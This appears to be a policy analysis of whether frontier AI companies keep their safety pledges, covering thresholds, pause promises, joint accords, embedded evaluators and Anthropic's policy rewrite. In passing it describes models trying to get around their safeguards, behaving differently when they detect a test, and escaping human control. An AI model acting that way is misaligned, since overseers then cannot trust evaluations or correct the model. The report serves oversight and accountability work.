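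Rivals' conduct can indirectly affect how Meta classifies a model. Meta's 2025 framework reserves the Critical level for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios on its list. If another company has already released a model that enables the same attack, Meta can argue that its own model doesn't uniquely enable it. Google wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

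### A threshold that is hard to define

Anthropic's delay promises depend on the threshold for automated AI research, which can be met in either of two ways. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as double the normal rate. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to making training nine times larger, Anthropic would have to see or expect one year's progress equivalent to making it roughly 81 times larger (9 × 9). Automation would also have to be a plausible cause of much of the increase.

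Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In July it decided that steady or slowing overall progress would not meet the second test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual rate and AI tools brought it back to normal, that doubling would not count. Anthropic's reason is that the trend might continue if the forces slowing research kept cancelling out the help from AI. That is a reasonable account of runaway acceleration, but it also means that AI could take over a large share of the research before this test triggered any promise.

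In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reported. METR, which had reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic's invitation, attributed much of the speedup to AI itself. The estimate resembles Anthropic's threshold but isn't directly comparable, because the threshold is defined by progress in overall capabilities, relative to a baseline without much help from AI.

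Anthropic may nonetheless have reached one of its thresholds. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of the policy. Techkoll labels its article as AI-written and based it only on the newspaper's headline and introduction, so it is weak evidence, particularly about which part was activated.

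### Stopping development or only release

A company can promise to withhold a dangerous model from the public, or to stop building it. Only the second promise covers harm that a model causes before its release. The Hugging Face attack showed that such harm can happen, because the model OpenAI was testing in July was unreleased.

OpenAI's framework restricts the release of models that reach its High level, and restricts both release and development at its Critical level. In 2025 OpenAI promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet the standard for that level. Meta likewise distinguishes models that it won't release from models that it will stop developing. Microsoft promised in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) to pause both development and deployment if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently reduce. Amazon promised in its *Frontier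 Model Safety Framework* (2025) not to deploy a model above its thresholds without appropriate safeguards.

Even a promise that covers development is only as demanding as the safeguards it requires. The article *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that OpenAI's 2025 text "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards don't state how confident OpenAI must be that the measures work. OpenAI has since become more specific about some safeguards, making a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. This monitoring requires roughly 20% more computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. An outsider can learn more from a measure like this than from a general promise of sufficient safeguards, because OpenAI has to keep devoting computing to it and an assessor could check whether it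 is running.

xAI took a different approach in 2025 by setting numerical limits. It aimed to release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions, such as requests for help with weapons, and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. These limits are easier to check than "sufficient" safeguards. However, they measure how a model behaves on particular tests and not how much damage it could do if someone got around its safeguards. The honesty limit is also very permissive, since a model could give dishonest answers on 49% of the test and still meet it.

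### Who judges whether a model is safe enough

All five companies have their own staff decide whether a model is safe enough to release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision. Anthropic created the trust to give people without a financial stake in the company a say in its governance.

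Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for a reader to meaningfully assess the conclusions. Anthropic's own officers and governance bodies decide whether both conditions hold. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request a review in other cases and to approve the choice of reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. At least 200 employees also see the full report, and Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns. These employees could notice a misleading public version even if no outsider saw the full report.

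OpenAI wrote in November that its safety decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" leaves open which decisions the group sees. OpenAI has also signed agreements with four outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assessors get access through these contracts rather than through the 2025 framework, which let OpenAI judge when outside testing was worthwhile.

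Google added a governance section to its framework in April 2026. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called this section thin and criticised Google for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. It still considered the update an improvement overall and praised Google's higher standard of protection against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals.

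### What "will" and "should" promise

A commitment's meaning can depend heavily on its verb, as two clauses in Anthropic's policy show. Both concern models that could help people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. In the column for its own plans, Anthropic writes, "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections", which include filters that block dangerous answers, limits on who can bypass the filters, and security controls. In the column for the industry, it writes that a developer "should make a strong argument" that its model won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

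Anthropic would break the first promise if it switched off its filters to save money. If it kept the filters running but users found a reliable way around them, it could no longer make the strong argument, but it may well have kept its word because it maintained its protections. It wouldn't have broken the second clause either, because that clause is a recommendation. Anthropic only "expect[s]" to meet it and adds that it can't make guarantees against attackers who keep adapting.

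Anthropic promises safeguards but only recommends the result they should achieve. If it had written "we will make a strong argument" without qualification, it would have had to act whenever the safeguards stopped working. It has a sensible reason to be cautious, because a company controls its own filters but not how inventive its attackers are, although outsiders care mainly about the result.

OpenAI's recent posts contain similar differences. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI didn't specify in that sentence who should require it, and it called full safety cases (comprehensive arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough) "an aspirational north star". In the November post, OpenAI wrote that it was already requiring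 a safety review at each stage. An outsider with access to the company's records could check the November statement, but the September one describes a rule that OpenAI thought should exist.

The word "we" can also make a commitment ambiguous. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors: "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". This could be a rule for OpenAI or advice to humanity. Anthropic announced a narrower but clearer rule on 30 November. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future models. Fourteen days may be too short to find a subtle danger, but an evaluator could check whether Anthropic had waited.

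### Who signed which joint pledge

The table below compares the joint pledges with the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Code's column is based on the European Commission's list of signatories in August 2025.

| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul | EU Code | The Accord, 2026 |
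|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Refused | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Safety and security chapter only | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | Joined in 2025 | No | Yes |
| Zhipu AI | No | Yes | No | No |
| MiniMax and 01.AI | No | Joined in 2025 | No | No |

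A "no" means only that the company's name is not on the list. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, may not have been invited to sign the Accord. All three Chinese companies had accepted the Seoul commitments, under which they were supposed to publish a framework, but none is among the twelve developers whose frameworks METR compared in December 2025.

In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that Meta would not sign the EU Code. He argued that it created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI said that it supported AI safety and would sign the Code's safety chapter, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. The AI Act still applies to both companies, and they have to show in some other way that they comply where they have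 not signed the Code.

### Amodei's call to slow down, and the replies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators at AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, but no company could take the second or third alone.

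Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators, while Musk posted "Dario is right", ANI reported. Outsiders could later check whether OpenAI kept Altman's pledge. In his post, Musk did not commit xAI to anything or specify which of the three steps he had in mind.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). His example suggests that a company can slow down on its own when a particular model raises concerns.

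Amodei and OpenAI have both since explained their reasons more fully. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI has great benefits. He wanted companies instead to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He also proposed laws that would require government agencies or licensed outsiders to test models. These laws would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

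On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. Developers would have to show that they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour before crossing the first threshold. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Companies' figures would be comparable only if they agreed on the test text and how to divide it into pieces.

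OpenAI cited the competitive harm from its own pause in September as a reason for common standards. Its main factual disagreement with Zuckerberg is over how far a delay sets a company back. His case for leaving the decision to each company is stronger if a company can delay a dangerous model without falling far behind. If it can't, companies will be tempted to avoid delays when they matter most.

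The delays of 2026 provide some evidence for both views. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all held back models or training without an industry-wide agreement, so a company can delay alone. But OpenAI complained of the cost, and Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "substantial" in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The companies also chose when to delay and for how long, and accepting a few weeks doesn't show that they would accept a year.

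### What a reasoned refusal reveals

Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all signed the Accord on 29 September, two weeks after Zuckerberg's remarks. An outsender could not have known from the signatures alone that the companies' leaders disagreed about whether the industry needed to slow down. A signature shows that a company found the whole text acceptable, or at least preferable to not signing, but not which parts it would have left out.

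xAI's partial signature of the EU Code is more informative in this respect. It separated the requirements on safety from those on copyright, and accepted the first while rejecting the second. Outsiders therefore have some reason to think that xAI's objections to the Code did not come from its safety requirements. They don't have the same information about a company that signed every chapter, which may have disliked the safety requirements but wanted a good relationship with the Commission.

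Because xAI could sign one chapter, an objection to the copyright rules can't by itself explain why Meta signed none. Kaplan's broader objections were about legal uncertainty and scope. Meta later signed the Accord, a single page that nobody can enforce in court. That fits Kaplan's objections, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Meta prefers promises that are easy to break. Outsiders could distinguish between these explanations by watching how Meta responds to a clear, narrow and legally binding safety rule. If legal uncertainty was the real problem, Meta should find such a rule easier to accept.

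A company's stated reason gives outsiders a claim to compare with its later conduct, though the reason can be an excuse and the company's lawyers will usually help to write it. Zuckerberg's position implies that Meta will delay dangerous models even if no agreement requires it to. Meta could make this easier to believe by publishing, before its next release, which test results would lead to another delay.

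## Do developers keep their promises, and can outsiders check?

### What companies disclosed about the White House commitments

The White House never specified what a company would have to do to keep its 2023 commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore turned 30 phrases from the eight commitments into yes-or-no indicators. For example, they drew four indicators from the seventh commitment: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

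Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 signatories on every indicator, 480 scores in all. A company got a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers did not count leaks, press reports, outside analysis or anything published after 31 December 2024. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (about 76%) and settled the rest with their colleagues. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

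The average score was 53%. Selected companies scored as follows:

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon | 67% |
| Meta | 67% |
| Nvidia | 50% |
| Apple | 13% |

Apple, the lowest scorer, had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better.

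Companies scored highest on watermarking, at 92%, but many got those points automatically because they make no audio or image models. They scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, or 8 of a possible 48 points. That commitment had three indicators: security for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two points each, two other companies got one each, and 11, including Meta and Nvidia, got none.

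Other scores suggest that companies are most willing to disclose information that also helps them sell their products. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

A zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only the sixth commitment requires companies to publish anything. A company may guard its weights carefully without saying how, since the details could help a thief. Even so, at least one company disclosed each of the three security measures, so the others could probably reveal more than they do. Some signatories develop few models of their own and have little to protect.

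A point also doesn't prove that a company fully kept its word. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with the commitment. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores cover only the White House commitments, so OpenAI's 83% doesn't reflect other promises, such as its 2023 promise of computing power for safety research.

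Some of the scores would probably be higher today, because California's Senate Bill 53 has made safety frameworks compulsory for large frontier developers since 1 January 2026 (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Anyone repeating the study would have to separate what companies disclose because of the pledge from what they disclose because of the law. They might also want to change the red-teaming indicators, because a company earns those points by testing its models even if a test leads to a break-in, as one of OpenAI's did in July 2026.

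### An older pledge without penalties

The study cannot show what the companies would have done if they hadn't signed. OpenAI, for example, hired outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before July 2023. To measure the effect of a pledge, researchers need to compare companies that made it with similar companies that didn't.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox made such a comparison for the chemical industry in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American chemical manufacturers adopted a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes of practice on safety and pollution. At the time, the trade association that ran it did not require outside inspections or punish members that fell short.

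King and Lenox compared the toxic emissions that each plant had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996 with those of plants of similar size in the same industry. They found that dirtier companies were more likely to belong to the programme, and that members cleaned up more slowly than non-members. One would expect this if careless companies can get the good reputation that comes with a pledge without paying to comply.

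The White House commitments of 2023 also had no inspections or penalties, so the result is a reason not to assume that they changed much. The comparison is imperfect, though, because chemical companies had to adopt Responsible Care to belong to their trade association, so membership was a weaker sign of their intentions than a separate signature would have been. A few famous AI developers also attract more scrutiny than thousands of chemical plants did, so a breach may harm them more.

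The study would be hard to repeat for AI. Nearly every leading developer has signed at least one pledge, so there are few non-signatories to compare them with, and developers do not have to report any standard measure comparable to tonnes of toxic emissions.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

Each signatory promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework before the February 2025 summit, a promise that is easy to check. By November 2025, nine months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 had done so. The other eight included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. MiniMax and 01.AI had joined only days before the deadline, which may excuse a delay, but hardly one of nine months.

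Signatories promised to publish a framework and also made a pause commitment. Only 8 of the 12 frameworks contained conditions for halting development, so 8 of the 20 signatories had put in writing when they would stop.

The number of published frameworks may have risen since, but a new one would be weaker evidence that a company had kept its word, because a large developer that publishes a framework after January 2026 may simply be obeying Californian law. The period before the law took effect is therefore the best test of whether signatories kept the pledge, and 60% of them did.

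Chinese developers have made safety promises despite the missing frameworks. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance, according to Zhang and colleagues. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. In July 2025, five more companies signed an updated version that called for stronger assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields".

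These promises are hard to check from outside. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but it hasn't published the results. Researchers who count only public documents could give it a zero even if it fully kept its promise.

### Grades and outside reviews

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has called for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, followed by Google DeepMind with a C. The other five, which included Meta and xAI, got a D or D−. Google DeepMind had objected that the previous edition left out much of the company's safety work.

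Such grades reflect whether a company does what the experts consider safe, not whether it keeps its promises. A company that promised very little and did all of it would still get a poor grade, while one that promised a lot could get a good grade after doing only most of it.

METR (2026) has come closer to checking a company against its own policy. In May it reviewed what Anthropic's February Risk Report said about automated AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions, among other problems.

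METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, though she did not present this as METR's official view.

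Even if Anthropic had crossed a threshold, it would have broken a promise only if it then failed to do what its policy requires, and its promises to delay also depend on what its rivals are doing. Still, Anthropic had invited METR to do a review, and METR publicly questioned its judgment on a central part of the policy. That is some evidence that invited reviewers can be openly critical.

### The September promise

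Most outside reviewers have seen only what a company chose to show them, often a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such testing can also miss dangers from models that only employees use, and dangers that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every model in use. Apollo Research hopes to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in finding current reviews inadequate, but its example supports that conclusion.

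The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 were supposed to see more. Anthropic's would observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Altman promised "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. All six signatories of the Accord later agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators, with deadlines starting on 31 December, but the agreement doesn't require them to provide employee-like access.

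Publication soon became a point of dispute. Both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. This is a real difficulty because some information, such as how fast a company's models are improving, is both commercially valuable to rivals and relevant to anyone assessing the danger.

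### Whom Anthropic has admitted

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted content.

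Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest, NDTV reported. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August report that covers chemical and biological weapons.

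Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator is harder to defend, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially, but it will pay Accenture directly, and the two firms have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide reported that a group of evaluators opposed this kind of arrangement in an open letter. Accenture is too large to depend on one client for its survival, but its staff who sell Anthropic's products may not welcome a harsh report from their colleagues.

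### Whom OpenAI has admitted

OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a particular task:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the safeguards on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides this into four questions, including whether training encourages such behaviour and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
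- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI missed in its largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. It also plans to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
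- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings, although it will also publish some of what it learns.

Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer without telling outsiders much about whether the company keeps its promises. The other three assessors will report to the public, so their terms matter more here. More is known about Apollo's terms than the others', partly from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting. The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic.

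| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluators can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | Code, data and model versions relevant to agreed questions, models and periods |
| What they can't see | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Internal Slack messages; anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
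| Whom they can talk to | Staff, under Anthropic's September promise | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| What they can publish | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, with narrow redactions | Two reports, from which OpenAI can remove confidential information but not unfavourable findings as such |

Critics argued that these terms fall well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read employees' messages on OpenAI's Slack, and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

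Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" and said the company wanted to quietly walk it back. His dismissal gives him a reason to be critical, but he had also been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knew what evaluators ask for. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to more employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

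In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme and praised the choice of assessors, but agreed that the programme didn't meet Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI's announcement linked the programme to the Accord without mentioning the pledge. The Accord demands less than the pledge, so if OpenAI wants outsiders to judge it by the Accord alone, it has weakened its commitment.

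"Employee-like" is vague, since employees of a large company don't all have access to the same information. But nearly all of them can message a colleague without asking permission, and Apollo's team can't. As of early December, OpenAI had therefore not kept Altman's promise on any ordinary reading of his words. It could still do so, because he set no deadline. Anthropic had come much closer to employee-like access with METR, but not with its other evaluators.

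### What an evaluator can establish

METR's study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving gives an early indication of how useful inside access is. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the study was separate from the September promise and had begun before it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, computing and unreleased models.

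Inside access let METR correct one of Anthropic's figures. Anthropic had said in a technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model that progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. METR got 1.9 on the same kind of measure because it included models Anthropic had not released, which an outsider working from public models could not have done. METR also learned that employees had estimated, in informal Slack polls, that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. It treated those estimates as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

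The study also shows the limits of such access. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR's overall estimate was a doubling, but that METR considered this very uncertain and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Even if the two measures were directly comparable, that range would leave open whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for a dramatic acceleration. More documents might not settle the question, because METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret the ones they had.

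According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers of the report saw much less evidence than METR did. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would have shown other developers how to go faster. That argument is reasonable. With the evidence redacted, the public has to rely on METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. METR could at least disclose the redactions and describe how they affected its findings.

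At OpenAI, Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a manager overruled a safety concern in a meeting that nobody recorded. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the employee said.

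An evaluator with the right records can check what a company did, such as whether it held a promised safety review. Showing that a model is safe is much harder. Suppose a model tries to get around its safeguards in 1 of every 1,000 tasks. An evaluator who reads the records of 300 randomly chosen tasks has a 26% chance of seeing an attempt (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). Reading 3,000 records raises the chance to 95%, provided the evaluator recognises the behaviour and it occurs in work that the agreement covers. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, so a clean result would be little evidence about the others. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

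Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Accountants, by contrast, can check a company's books against settled rules. Companies also rarely make safety claims precise enough to prove false. Even a model's good results on a test of its behaviour may only mean that training taught it to pass the test.

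Companies could make an evaluator's job easier by writing more promises as precise as Anthropic's 14-day wait for new models. They also still choose their own evaluators. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back, and one that knows this may soften its report without being asked. METR criticized Anthropic in May, and Anthropic still gave it employee-like access five months later. No one knows whether a company would be as tolerant of a report that threatened to delay its next model, because that has not happened yet.

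## What does it mean when a company drops a promise, or pauses without having made one?

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the industry's best-known commitment to pause. That summer Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work, mostly without a pledge that clearly required it. A company's promise to pause can therefore be a poor guide to whether it will.

### What Anthropic had promised

Until February, Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more dangerous models. Anthropic called this policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. If its staff couldn't show a model was safely below a threshold, Anthropic would treat it as having crossed that threshold.

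A pause was only one of several possible steps. If a model needed the third level, ASL-3, and Anthropic couldn't meet that standard immediately, the company would first look for a temporary measure that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the model's weights to an isolated network. If that failed, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. Meanwhile, it would not train another model that was at least as capable. If a model already in training became that capable, Anthropic would "pause training" until its security against theft met the standard. Training could resume before safeguards against misuse by customers were in place.

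The promise was vaguer for more capable models. Anthropic expected them to need ASL-4 but never fully defined that standard, and promised only to define it before training or deploying a model that required it.

The policy also had an escape clause. PC Gamer found a line in the first version, from September 2023, saying that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's models outgrew its safety procedures. That version allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, broadened the exception. Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival had passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models,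 and press the US government to act.

### What changed on paper

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), by Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy organisation GovAI, describes the rewrite as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if rivals adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead.

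The table compares what Anthropic could do under each text if it had a very capable model without adequate safeguards.

| Situation | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Delay for as long as the lead is significant |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards and poses a serious risk | May lower its requirements if it admits the danger and lobbies for regulation | May continue if it explains why in a Risk Report |
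| Rivals are close, but their safeguards are unknown | Pause | May continue |

The two texts differ most in the last row. In the case described in the third row, Anthropic had never firmly promised to stop. The old promise to pause also covered models that could help people make weapons, which the new promises to delay do not cover.

Anthropic also removed a lower threshold for automated research, which a model would have crossed if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The timing looks awkward because on 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but wrote that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult. Crossing the threshold would probably not have forced a pause. The old policy required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had introduced in May 2025, and a written case that it had dealt with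 the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. Anthropic had just published a report on much the same subject.

Anthropic mainly gave up a promise about future safeguards, including security strong enough to stop a government from stealing its models. It now recommends that level of security to the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

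### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change besides the collective action problem: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the requirements at higher levels would be very hard for a single company to meet.

Biological risk is an example of the ambiguity Anthropic described. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but few people are persuaded when it is unclear whether a model has crossed it.

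This is a good reason to expect less from thresholds as warnings, but a weaker reason to drop a promise to pause, because the old policy already treated a model as dangerous when its risk was uncertain.

To show how difficult the requirements were, Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called SL5, its highest security level, "currently not possible". A company that promised to pause until it reached SL5 might have to wait for years. However, Williams and Freund equate the next standard in Anthropic's old policy with SL4, one level lower, so the quotation doesn't show that Anthropic couldn't have met its next obligation. SL5 was still relevant, because Anthropic had warned in the old policy that the most advanced research models might need more than SL4.

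Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Williams and Freund add another reason, which is that a company has an incentive not to admit it has crossed a threshold that triggers an expensive pause. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, Anthropic was plainer about the commercial motive, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

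### Was the old promise ever credible?

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything, and many now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business.

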